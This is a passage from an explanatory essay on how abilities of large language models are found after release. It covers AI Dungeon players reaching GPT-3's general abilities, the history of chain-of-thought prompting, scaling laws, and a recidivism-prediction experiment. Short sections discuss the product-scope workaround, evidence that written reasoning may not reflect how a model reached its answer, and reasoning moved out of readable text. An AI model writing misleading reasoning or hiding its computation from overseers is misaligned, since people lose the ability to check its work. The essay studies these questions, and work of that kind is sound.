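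The Italian is the weakest of his examples, because OpenAI had chosen to keep other languages in GPT-3's training text, unlike GPT-2's, and they made up 7% of the words. The websites are a stronger example. OpenAI already knew about the Python, and a programmer on its staff could have tried JavaScript in a few minutes, but apparently nobody did, or at least nobody told Amodei. The article doesn't give the user's name or the date of the tweet, so it doesn't show how long the ability went unnoticed.

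The million is a figure of speech, since a single user was enough. But a larger number of users makes it more likely that someone will think of a rare use. Suppose one person in 100,000 would think of a particular use. A team of 100 testers then has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a million users will include about ten. Users also have jobs, hobbies and odd ideas that a testing team lacks, but they find the ability only after the model has been released. Amodei raised this problem in the same talk, saying that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

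### AI Dungeon

Users can also discover that a product does more than its makers intended. In the text adventure game AI Dungeon, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Its makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that players who found the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, and that some had its characters do arithmetic. The paper, several of whose authors had worked on GPT-3, calls this "general backdoor access to GPT-3".

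It was possible because the game accepted any text and passed it to the model. Fine-tuning had made fantasy stories more probable without erasing what else the model had learned. If a player writes that a wizard unrolls a scroll on how vaccines work and begins to read it aloud, the most natural continuation is an explanation of vaccines, which the model can produce from what it learned in pre-training.

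Ganguli and colleagues say that the game had all of GPT-3's capabilities. That may be too strong, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its new specialty, and they describe the case in two sentences without comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. But people without direct access to GPT-3 could reach it by playing, and even a partial backdoor is a problem for anyone who tries to control a model by controlling its uses. A reviewer who assessed AI Dungeon as a game would probably have checked it for violent or sexual stories, and would have had no reason to ask whether it gave medical advice. The players discovered that GPT-3's existing abilities were still available in a product built for something else.

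### Induction heads

GPT-3's makers could measure in-context learning but could not explain how the model did it. Research on copying provided a partial explanation. According to Holtzman and colleagues, Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed that Transformers copied words from their input, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues looked inside such networks to find which parts were responsible. They examined attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens the model uses at the current position, and found that some were copying heads. This led to the discovery of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied further in 2022.

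In its simplest form, an induction head continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose an article has mentioned a woman called Ada Quimby and has now reached "Ada" again. A head in an earlier layer has added information about the previous token to each token's internal representation, so the representation of "Quimby" includes information about "Ada". The induction head compares the current token with this information at earlier positions, finds the match at "Quimby", and makes that word more probable as the next one. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data, because the head uses only the text it is given.

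Literal copying cannot solve the letter puzzle, however. The prompt ends with an equals sign, and the words after the earlier equals signs are "inevitably", "garden" and "window", all of which would be wrong answers. To produce "market", the head would have to copy something more abstract, such as the relation between the two sides of each line. Holtzman and colleagues report that induction heads can copy abstract patterns computed by earlier layers, and that these heads "appear to be responsible" for in-context learning. They add that nobody has fully catalogued the kinds of pattern matching the heads perform. The explanation is therefore most convincing for repeated text and much less complete for tasks like translation. Bowman wrote in the same year that no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge or reasoning a model uses to produce a given output.

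Researchers discovered induction heads a year or two after few-shot learning. Until then, GPT-3's users wrote few-shot prompts without knowing why they worked. Even a researcher who had known about induction heads in advance could not have predicted from them that GPT-3 would translate French fairly well but fail to reverse the letters of a word.

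## Step-by-step prompting and the late discovery of reasoning

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 tested arithmetic by asking for the answer directly. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but failed at most multiplication. By July, people playing AI Dungeon had got a version of GPT-3 to solve harder sums that had seemed beyond it from the paper's results. They did this by having a character in the story explain the calculation one step at a time.

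Researchers later called this a chain of thought, meaning the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. The players could only type text and had no access to the model's parameters, so the ability must already have been there when OpenAI published the model's poor scores. The prompts used in those tests had failed to elicit it.

### From a text adventure to the journals

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern Branwen credits the discovery of step-by-step prompting to players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's API, the paid service that let outsiders send prompts to GPT-3. A player might write that a patient schoolteacher who likes to explain her work is asked for 17 × 24. The model would then likely continue that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that together they make 408. If asked for the product alone, it would usually print a wrong number.

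Branwen's bibliography of the subject, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, lists the oldest examples. They include anonymous 2020 threads from the video game board of the web forum 4chan, where people worked through problems with fictional characters such as Holo the Wise Wolf, and two posts of 17 July 2020 by a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid. The evidence is anecdotal. People tend to post their successes, and a player who asks a character the right sub-questions does part of the reasoning. But guessing rarely gives the right answer to a two-digit multiplication, so a few real successes were enough to show that GPT-3 could do more than its published scores suggested.

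GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about chance, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and this failure had looked hard to fix. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2020 piece by Brockman on this test, titled "Word in Context: Agent and Agent Clarification (69% Dev)". "Dev" refers to the development set, the questions on which people tune their methods, so 69% may somewhat overstate the prompt's accuracy, though it is still well above GPT-3's earlier score.

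Reynolds and McDonell published the first academic treatment, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, in February 2021. They credited KaryoKleptid and another user, Zachary Robertson, with getting GPT-3 to break mathematical problems into steps through dialogue, and noted that people had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. Their own experiment, on translation, showed that a plain test could badly underestimate the model's ability. They used a version of GPT-3 that they believed had 13 billion parameters. With the prompt format from OpenAI's paper, it scored 18.7 BLEU without examples and 27.9 with ten. With a prompt containing only the two language names, colons and the French phrase, it scored 33.3 without examples. Adding one example to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

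Controlled measurements of the effect of writing out steps came later. In *Show Your Work*, released at the end of 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". Most of their experiments involved fine-tuning, but some used only a prompt. In one of these, a model with 137 billion parameters, given four worked examples, evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it first wrote out the value of each term.

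Nye and colleagues also asked the model to predict the output of short Python programs, and nearly missed its ability to do so by tracing them line by line. With three examples in the prompt, the model traced the programs but kept the original variable name in the last line, where the scoring software expected "output". Its accuracy was roughly zero under strict scoring. It rose to 26.5% when they accepted the right value under the original name, compared with 11% for direct answers.

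Two better-known papers followed in 2022. In January, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the technique its usual name and tested it widely. In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a single sentence to the prompt produced much of the same effect.

| Date | Who | What they added | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
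|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players and API users | Arithmetic through step-by-step dialogue | 2 |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | A written account of the technique, with credit to users | 9 |
| December 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Measured gains from scratchpads | 19 |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Many tasks and models, with controls | 20 |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | One sentence in place of worked examples | 24 |

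### Who discovered it

Hobbyists discovered the capability in about two months, but anyone who relied on published measurements had to wait more than a year and a half.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes chains of thought as "half-discovered, half-devised in 2022". Branwen says that academic groups rediscovered them, and a 2026 article by Reisner in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* is titled "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Branwen is not neutral, since he publicised the trick on his GPT-3 page in 2020, but the earlier date doesn't depend on his word, because Reynolds and McDonell cited two of the users eleven months before the January 2022 paper. The discovery therefore predates 2022, which is about when most researchers took notice.

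Step-by-step prompting had precedents, so calling it "invented" goes too far. In 2017 Ling and colleagues trained a network to write out a rationale in ordinary language while solving algebra problems, and in 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on written solutions. Wei and colleagues name both as forerunners, but wanted to avoid the work of writing the thousands of good solutions that such training requires.

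In 2017, Ling and colleagues showed that researchers could train a network to produce its working. The players' 2020 posts showed that a network trained to predict web text would produce its working without being trained to, and would get more answers right as a result. This second finding is the discovery of a capability after training, and the players have the best claim to it. The later papers found out how large the effect was, on which tasks it held and which models showed it.

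### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues changed ordinary few-shot prompting only by adding the working to each example answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The new version first shows that Roger started with 5 balls, that two cans of three make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

The question that followed was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the ordinary examples, the model answered 27. After the examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

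The team wrote eight such examples by hand, did not tune them, and used the same eight on four of their five sets of mathematical word problems. They tested five model families, three of them (OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM) in several sizes. The hardest set was GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems that take several steps. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM solved about 18% of them with ordinary examples and 57% with chains of thought. The previous best system, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its solutions, had reached 55%. OpenAI had reported that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

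Chains of thought helped very little or did harm on single-step problems, which makes sense if the benefit comes from breaking a problem up. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues found gains only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

That threshold is approximate. The researchers tested LaMDA at 68 and 137 billion parameters, PaLM at 62 and 540 billion, and GPT-3 at what they presumed to be 6.7 and 175 billion. Any threshold between about 70 and 137 billion would have produced the same pattern, and it could differ between families. Still, it helps explain why nobody had found the technique with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

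The gain might come from some side effect of the longer examples rather than from the steps themselves. Wei and colleagues tested three possible side effects on the largest LaMDA and PaLM models.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" first tested whether the benefit came from setting up the equation, by having the model write only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, so the words mattered too, probably because they helped the model work out which quantities belong in the equation.

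In the next test, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, with one dot for each character in the equation. The dots carry no content, but they give the model more computation before it answers, because it runs once for every token. The model scored about the same as it did without steps. This rules out the idea that any delay before the answer is enough, at least for a model that was never trained to use dots. It is weaker evidence against extra computation in general, because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought, so the dots added less computation than the steps did.

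Finally, they put the reasoning after the answer. If the same explanations helped only by activating relevant knowledge in the model, the order should not have mattered, but the scores were again about the same as without steps. This is the most informative of the three controls because it shows that the steps help only when they come before the answer, where the model can use them to produce it.

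The result also did not depend on one person's writing style. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same questions, and the original writer wrote a terser set. The team also drew three sets of examples at random from GSM8K's training questions. Scores varied, but all of these prompts beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin.

### One added sentence

Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They wrote the question, began the answer with "Let's think step by step", and let the model continue. They then fed the whole text back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that software could read.

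Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The five-word sentence raised the model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It helped more than eight examples that gave answers without steps, which brought the scores to only 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight examples with steps did better than the sentence, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

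Some of the other gains in the paper are partly artefacts of how answers were scored. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, and without the sentence the model scored 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the low score must mostly reflect answers that the software could not read as a yes or a no. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer is" instead, the score without reasoning rose to 54.3%, and the apparent gain of 42 points disappeared. The same change raised the starting score on a coin-flipping puzzle from 12.8% to 53.8%, so the improvement to 87.8% was smaller but still real. The arithmetic results barely changed.

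On a test of common sense, the sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. This result fits the subtitle of a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues, "Chain-of-thought helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning", which is listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*.

The scores above don't establish that adding five words to the prompt would have improved GPT-3's reasoning on the day OpenAI published it. They come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on data gathered from its API up to June 2021. By then, users had been asking for step-by-step answers for almost a year, and some of that data may have taught the model to respond to such requests. The July 2020 posts are better evidence about the original GPT-3, though they involve more elaborate prompts and give no success rates.

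The sentence also fails on some tasks that require steps. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tried two versions of it on addition with commas between the digits, and neither worked. A detailed scratchpad did work, but a tester who tried only the sentence would have recorded a failure.

### Why writing the steps helps

A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the model starts with the answer, it has to do the entire calculation within those layers, however long it is. Nye and colleagues think this is at least part of why models that can write a program often can't predict its output.

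Writing out steps loosens the limit. To answer the cafeteria question with steps, the model needs one pass to produce the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3". Every later pass can then use that 3 through attention, because it is part of the text. The text serves as a working memory, and a longer problem gets more passes. Nye and colleagues add that writing a result down also records it as a definite symbol. This helps keep small errors from building up, as they can when a quantity exists only as a pattern of activations that may be slightly off.

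Akyürek and Akyürek tested the memory explanation by removing parts of a scratchpad that recorded the digit to write and the digit to carry for each column of an addition. When they removed those two values, accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the model that it was "a perfect calculator" instead of "a robot" made little or no difference. But the scratchpad didn't help when numbers were in the usual format without commas, which the model already handled quite well. The model's software doesn't split such numbers into single digits, so they suspected that it had learned some other method for adding them, which the column-by-column procedure didn't match.

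Branwen offers some simple arithmetic for why small improvements in each step matter so much. Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, each goes right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the answer. Then

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = p^n.$$

| Success per step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1% raises the chance of getting every step of a five-step problem right from 59% to 95%. Branwen guesses that a model answering directly might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much.

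The formula alone doesn't explain why writing the steps down helps, because unwritten steps can go wrong too. Writing helps if it makes each step easy enough. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time when it answers directly. If it splits the problem into five steps and gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time. At 75% per step, that falls to 24%, which is worse than answering directly. This would explain why some small models in the 2022 tests did worse with chains of thought than without.

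Wei and colleagues also checked some of the chains by hand, and the results roughly fit the formula. Of 50 LaMDA chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with a calculation slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence, which a model of small independent slips does not describe well.

The formula also assumes that nothing catches a mistake. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a scratchpad preserves earlier results but does not check the steps between them. One remedy is to sample many chains for the same question and take the most common final answer, because correct chains tend to agree more often than wrong ones do. Kojima and colleagues report that this raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4% with worked examples, and from 43.0% to 70.1% with the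 single sentence. PaLM could evidently produce correct solutions to many problems that it failed on a single try.

Branwen speculates that models didn't write out steps unprompted, even though steps help so much, because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from. A question on a web page is usually followed directly by its answer, so a model that imitates such pages answers immediately and gets it wrong. The training objective produced both the skill and a tendency not to use it, which is a good part of why testers who asked plain questions did not find it.

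### Training models to write steps unasked

Developers soon trained models to reason step by step. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, training models on step-by-step text written by other models was standard by 2023. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers call reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering without being asked to. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and described its method in the title of its paper as "Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning".

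In the simplest form of this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Mathematics and programming suit it best because a program can check whether an answer is correct or whether code runs. Nobody has to write example solutions, which largely removes the expense that Wei and colleagues wanted to avoid. Researchers disagree about how much this training adds new ability and how much it brings out ability the model already had from pre-training.

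Models that developers don't sell for reasoning have also begun to write out their steps. In the title of a 2025 article in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, Maini asks why "non-thinking" models have started "thinking out loud". Current models often write their steps without being asked, so a tester today is less likely to repeat the mistake of 2020.

Reasoning models have since reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open research question, on its first attempt. Written steps do not fully explain these results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that ordinary software often guides these systems and checks their output, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the unit distance proof involved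 no such help.

Written steps may not remain the only way for a model to work through a long problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. In published designs of this type, the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, which adds computation without adding text. The report originated with The Information and reached Slashdot through TechCrunch, so its details deserve some caution. If the report is accurate, users can no longer read some of the kind of reasoning that players saw on their screens in 2020.

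### Whether the steps show how the model got its answer

A chain of thought may help a model without accurately showing how it reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. Wei and colleagues left open whether it is one. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues titled "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think", and the evidence has grown since reasoning models arrived.

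Quanta Magazine describes several of the experiments. Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones in a formal reasoning task, and the model did no worse. When they trained a model only on correct chains, it sometimes wrote an invalid chain and still reached the right solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could replace a readable chain. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that when openly available reasoning models answered mathematics questions, between 30% and 60% of the steps they wrote had minimal effect on the answer.

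The later result with dots need not contradict the 2022 control, in which dots were useless. Wei and colleagues tested dots on models that had learned only from ordinary text, where a row of dots rarely stands for a calculation. A network that has learned to compute while producing dots could well benefit from them. On that reading, the 2022 result holds for prompted models, and the later one is a warning that training can separate the useful computation from the visible words.

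Finding that some steps can be removed without affecting the answer is also weaker evidence against the written reasoning than it seems. Reasoning models often repeat themselves and recheck results, and deleting a second check of a correct sum will change nothing. Researchers have the same difficulty when two units in a network carry the same information, because removing one can have no effect even if the network uses both. And if 30% to 60% of the steps hardly matter, the remaining 40% to 70% have some effect.

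The results with swapped chains are harder to dismiss. If wrong steps help as much as right ones, the benefit cannot come from what the steps mean. Kambhampati thinks the words may be incidental. He hypothesizes that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to retrieve something resembling a solution from its training.

This fits his own experiment better than the older ones. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were correct throughout and two had reached the answer by coincidence. If the steps were only mumbling, many more of the chains with correct answers should have been faulty, and leaving the carried digits out of a scratchpad should not have hurt performance much. Part of the difference probably comes from training. The prompted models of 2022 were copying the form of human explanations, in which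 the conclusion follows from the steps. A reasoning model is rewarded for its final answer, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this gives it any incentive to write faithful steps.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to the newest models, because many of the experiments used smaller, openly available ones. Bubeck dismisses a related critique by researchers at Apple as the product of a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought from their reasoning models. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

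A model's answers are safer evidence of what it can do than the reasoning steps it writes out. GPT-3's correct answers to multiplication problems in 2020 showed that it could multiply, however it computed them. The steps are useful for finding where an attempt went wrong, and Nye and colleagues used them that way. But a tester who finds no sign in a chain of thought of some other ability, or of a plan to use it, has learned little about whether the model has either.

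## The 2022 argument that large models are both predictable and surprising

Before GPT-3 came out, OpenAI's researchers knew a formula for how a language model's loss falls as the model grows, but it didn't predict that GPT-3 could multiply if a character in a story explained the calculation. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", which Anthropic published in February 2022, explains how a model's loss can be predictable while its specific abilities are surprising. Ganguli and colleagues call this combination "paradoxical". The summary on Anthropic's website calls it "unusual", which fits better because predictable loss and surprising abilities don't contradict each other.

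Their argument has five steps:

1. A developer who adds parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions can predict how far the loss will fall.
2. On average, models with lower loss do better at many tasks.
3. Developers can therefore estimate what a larger model will cost and expect it to be useful, so they build it.
4. Nobody can say beforehand which tasks the model will manage, what people will type into it or what it will answer.
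5. Developers therefore have strong reasons to release models whose effects they can't foresee.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" bases its argument on four features of large models. Smooth general scaling supports steps 1 and 2. Abrupt specific scaling, open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs support step 4.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the separate points were not new. Six months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had paired emergence with what they called homogenization, the growing dependence of many products on the same few models. If hundreds of products rely on a model with unknown flaws, they all inherit those flaws. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, praised Bommasani and colleagues for identifying both themes but thought they had not followed them to their logical conclusions. Ganguli and colleagues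 mainly added the link in step 3, that the predictable aspects of large models give companies a reason to build them, even though other aspects are unpredictable.

### A formula for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted formulas to their losses. When data and training time are plentiful, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ like this:

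$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

This is a power law, which means that multiplying $N$ by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, wherever one starts. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Making the model ten times larger multiplies it by 0.84. Putting round numbers into the formula gives:

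| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% |

The last column is $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. The two bottom rows are forecasts because they go beyond the models Kaplan and colleagues trained. The exact losses also depend on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens.

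Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Because these exponents are small, the loss falls steadily but slowly as data or computing power increases. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about $2^{20}$, or a million, times as much computing power.

Bowman reports that OpenAI later used such a law to accurately predict a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance, by fitting a trend to small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources needed for GPT-4.

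The practical advice changed faster than the formula. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra computing power mostly for larger models and much less for more data, which led to the development of models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues refined this advice in 2022. Researchers still lack an agreed explanation of why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. The claim that large models are predictable therefore rests on a pattern that has held so far over a very wide range. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it ending, though they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

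Step 2 is weaker than step 1. Ganguli and colleagues use "general capability" to mean both the falling loss and the better task results that tend to come with it. The loss follows a formula closely, but they describe its link to task results as a loose correlation that holds on average and implies nothing about any particular task.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" tests one task in an appendix. Language models of several sizes received a film viewer's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 earlier ratings, and predicted how many stars out of five the viewer would give another film. The typical error (root mean square error) fell smoothly from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. Extending the trend across model sizes, the paper estimates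 that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, which would give a company reason not to invest in one for this task.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Performance on a single task may change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues cite published results on arithmetic, a test of academic knowledge and writing short programs. They argue that this happens because one task makes up only a tiny part of everything a model predicts. They compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

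An invented example shows how little one ability can affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the training text is the answer to an addition problem. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, and a larger one gives it 80%. The loss on those tokens drops from 6.91 to 0.22, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only about 0.00007. According to the formula, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the average loss by 0.32, nearly 5,000 times as much, so someone looking at the curve would not notice that the model had learned to add.

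Average performance could improve smoothly even if a thousand skills each appeared suddenly at a different model size. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it shows only that jumps are possible, because the average could also improve smoothly if every skill improved gradually. Finding out how often jumps occur requires measuring many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues offered only their impression, from experience, that abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

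### Predicting who will reoffend

Open-ended inputs are another source of surprise, because whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until someone enters the right prompt. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that people did not usually give to language models: predicting whether a person accused of a crime will commit another.

American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS for this purpose. The news organisation ProPublica published data on more than 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS risk scores and whether they reoffended within two years. In 2018 Dressel and Farid turned such records into short descriptions and asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to make the same prediction. Each description gives the defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, then asks whether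 the defendant will commit another crime within two years.

Ganguli and colleagues gave the same descriptions to language models. Each prompt started with 50 cases with their answers, less than 1% of the data. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They ran the test both with and without mentioning the defendant's race.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio of false-positive rates, Black to white |
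|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Largest model (52 billion parameters), race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| Largest model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system expected to. For COMPAS, it was 45% among Black defendants and 24% among white defendants. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups suffer this error equally often. The 52-billion-parameter model had lower rates than COMPAS for both groups, 30% and 12.6%, when the prompt included race. It made this kind of mistake less often than COMPAS did, but distributed it more unequally. (Those two rates give a ratio of about 2.4, not 2.21, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

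Accuracy rose with model size, and the imbalance also rose, starting at about 12 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the bias came partly from the 50 examples and partly from the models' training text.

They caution that there are many ways to measure fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. They found no clear trend with model size on another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants. They also note that data of this kind contain errors and biases in what was recorded, and that a precise comparison with COMPAS is difficult because it is proprietary.

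"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares the models' accuracy with that of COMPAS, but not with the simple baseline of giving the same answer for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much skill 63% represents.

Ganguli and colleagues agree with critics who think machine learning should not be used to predict reoffending at all, and they say that nobody should use language models for it. They chose the task for that reason. Readers might have overlooked the harm in a less objectionable task, but here the mere existence of the ability is a problem. A general text predictor had developed this ability, and its makers learned of it only because they went looking.

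The experiment is good evidence that untested uses exist, but weaker evidence that they are hard to foresee. Untrained volunteers had already managed the task from the same short descriptions, and someone who knew that the model could read English and learn from examples might have guessed that it would do about as well. Making the discovery only required giving the model a prompt that had been in print since 2018.

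The fourth feature, open-ended outputs, has less to do with undiscovered abilities. Even when the input is fixed, the answer may be irrelevant, false or offensive. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model to say something offensive. It replied with a list of offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. They also had models of different sizes continue 1,000 snippets of web text, 25 times each, and scored the results for toxicity with software that detects rude or disrespectful language. Toxicity increased smoothly with model size, so a developer could have forecast this harm by extrapolating from smaller models.

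### Why companies build what they cannot foresee

For most research, a company cannot predict the cost or the result. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws changed this for language models. A developer can calculate the cost of reaching a given loss and, if something valuable improves as the loss falls, estimate the return as well. A search company, for example, doesn't need to know which queries a better model will help with, because its profit depends on the average over all of them.

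Engineers also use scaling laws in their daily work. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, for example, they know to look for a bug. But in this argument, the laws mainly affect the people who approve budgets. Bowman similarly writes that the laws let research teams propose training runs costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be valuable.

Ganguli and colleagues say that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. Bommasani and colleagues had also written about derisking foundation models, but they meant reducing the danger from unknown flaws and abilities. Scaling laws protect investors from paying for a useless model, but they don't reduce this danger, which includes a model turning out to be useful for something harmful.

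Besides making money, companies build large models because they are useful for science and bring prestige, which helps recruit researchers. As evidence that such incentives work, Ganguli and colleagues cite the models of GPT-3's size that companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing about a year after GPT-3.

That wave fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Companies could have copied GPT-3 because they saw that it worked, without consulting any formula. Five of the paper's authors had also written the scaling-law paper at OpenAI, so they had seen from inside how such decisions were made. But they also worked for a company that was building large models, which gave them an interest in saying that incentives made the race hard to avoid.

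Bowman compares a new model to a mystery box and adds that the laboratory can't tell what it will have to do to deploy the contents responsibly. The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A buyer who opens a mystery box sees everything inside, but the developer of a language model finds only some of its capabilities before selling access, and customers are left to find more.

### Where the surprise comes from

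An ability can go undiscovered even if it improves without sudden jumps. In the recidivism experiment, accuracy grew with model size, but nobody knew about the ability until someone asked the model the right question.

A system can have unknown abilities only if its interface doesn't limit what people ask and its training has produced more skills than anyone has listed. A program that repeats whatever the user types accepts any text, but it has no hidden abilities to discover. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that systems with open-ended inputs and outputs have existed for decades. They say the new systems differ in how much they can do and across how many subjects.

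One remaining objection is that the argument would apply to every general tool. The makers of the first spreadsheet programs could not have listed what people would do with them, and some of those uses were surely harmful, yet the makers could still expect profits. If the argument applies equally to spreadsheets, it doesn't identify anything distinctive about language models.

The main difference is who supplies the method. A spreadsheet user who wants to predict reoffending has to choose a formula and build it from the program's functions. A language model's user only has to describe the task, and the method, whatever it is, comes from training. This difference is large for writing a poem or explaining vaccines, but smaller for the recidivism experiment than Ganguli and colleagues suggest, since anyone with 50 solved cases and a spreadsheet could also have fitted a crude formula. So the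 objection holds against open-endedness alone, but not against the combination of open inputs and skills that nobody programmed.

It is harder to tell whether the capabilities were unknown because the models are unpredictable or because people had barely looked for them. Ganguli and colleagues write in their introduction that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time", but in their conclusion they make only the weaker claim that these are difficult to anticipate, which is what their evidence supports.

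*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a definition that helps. It measures how unpredictable a system is by the error of the best available predictor. In simplified form,

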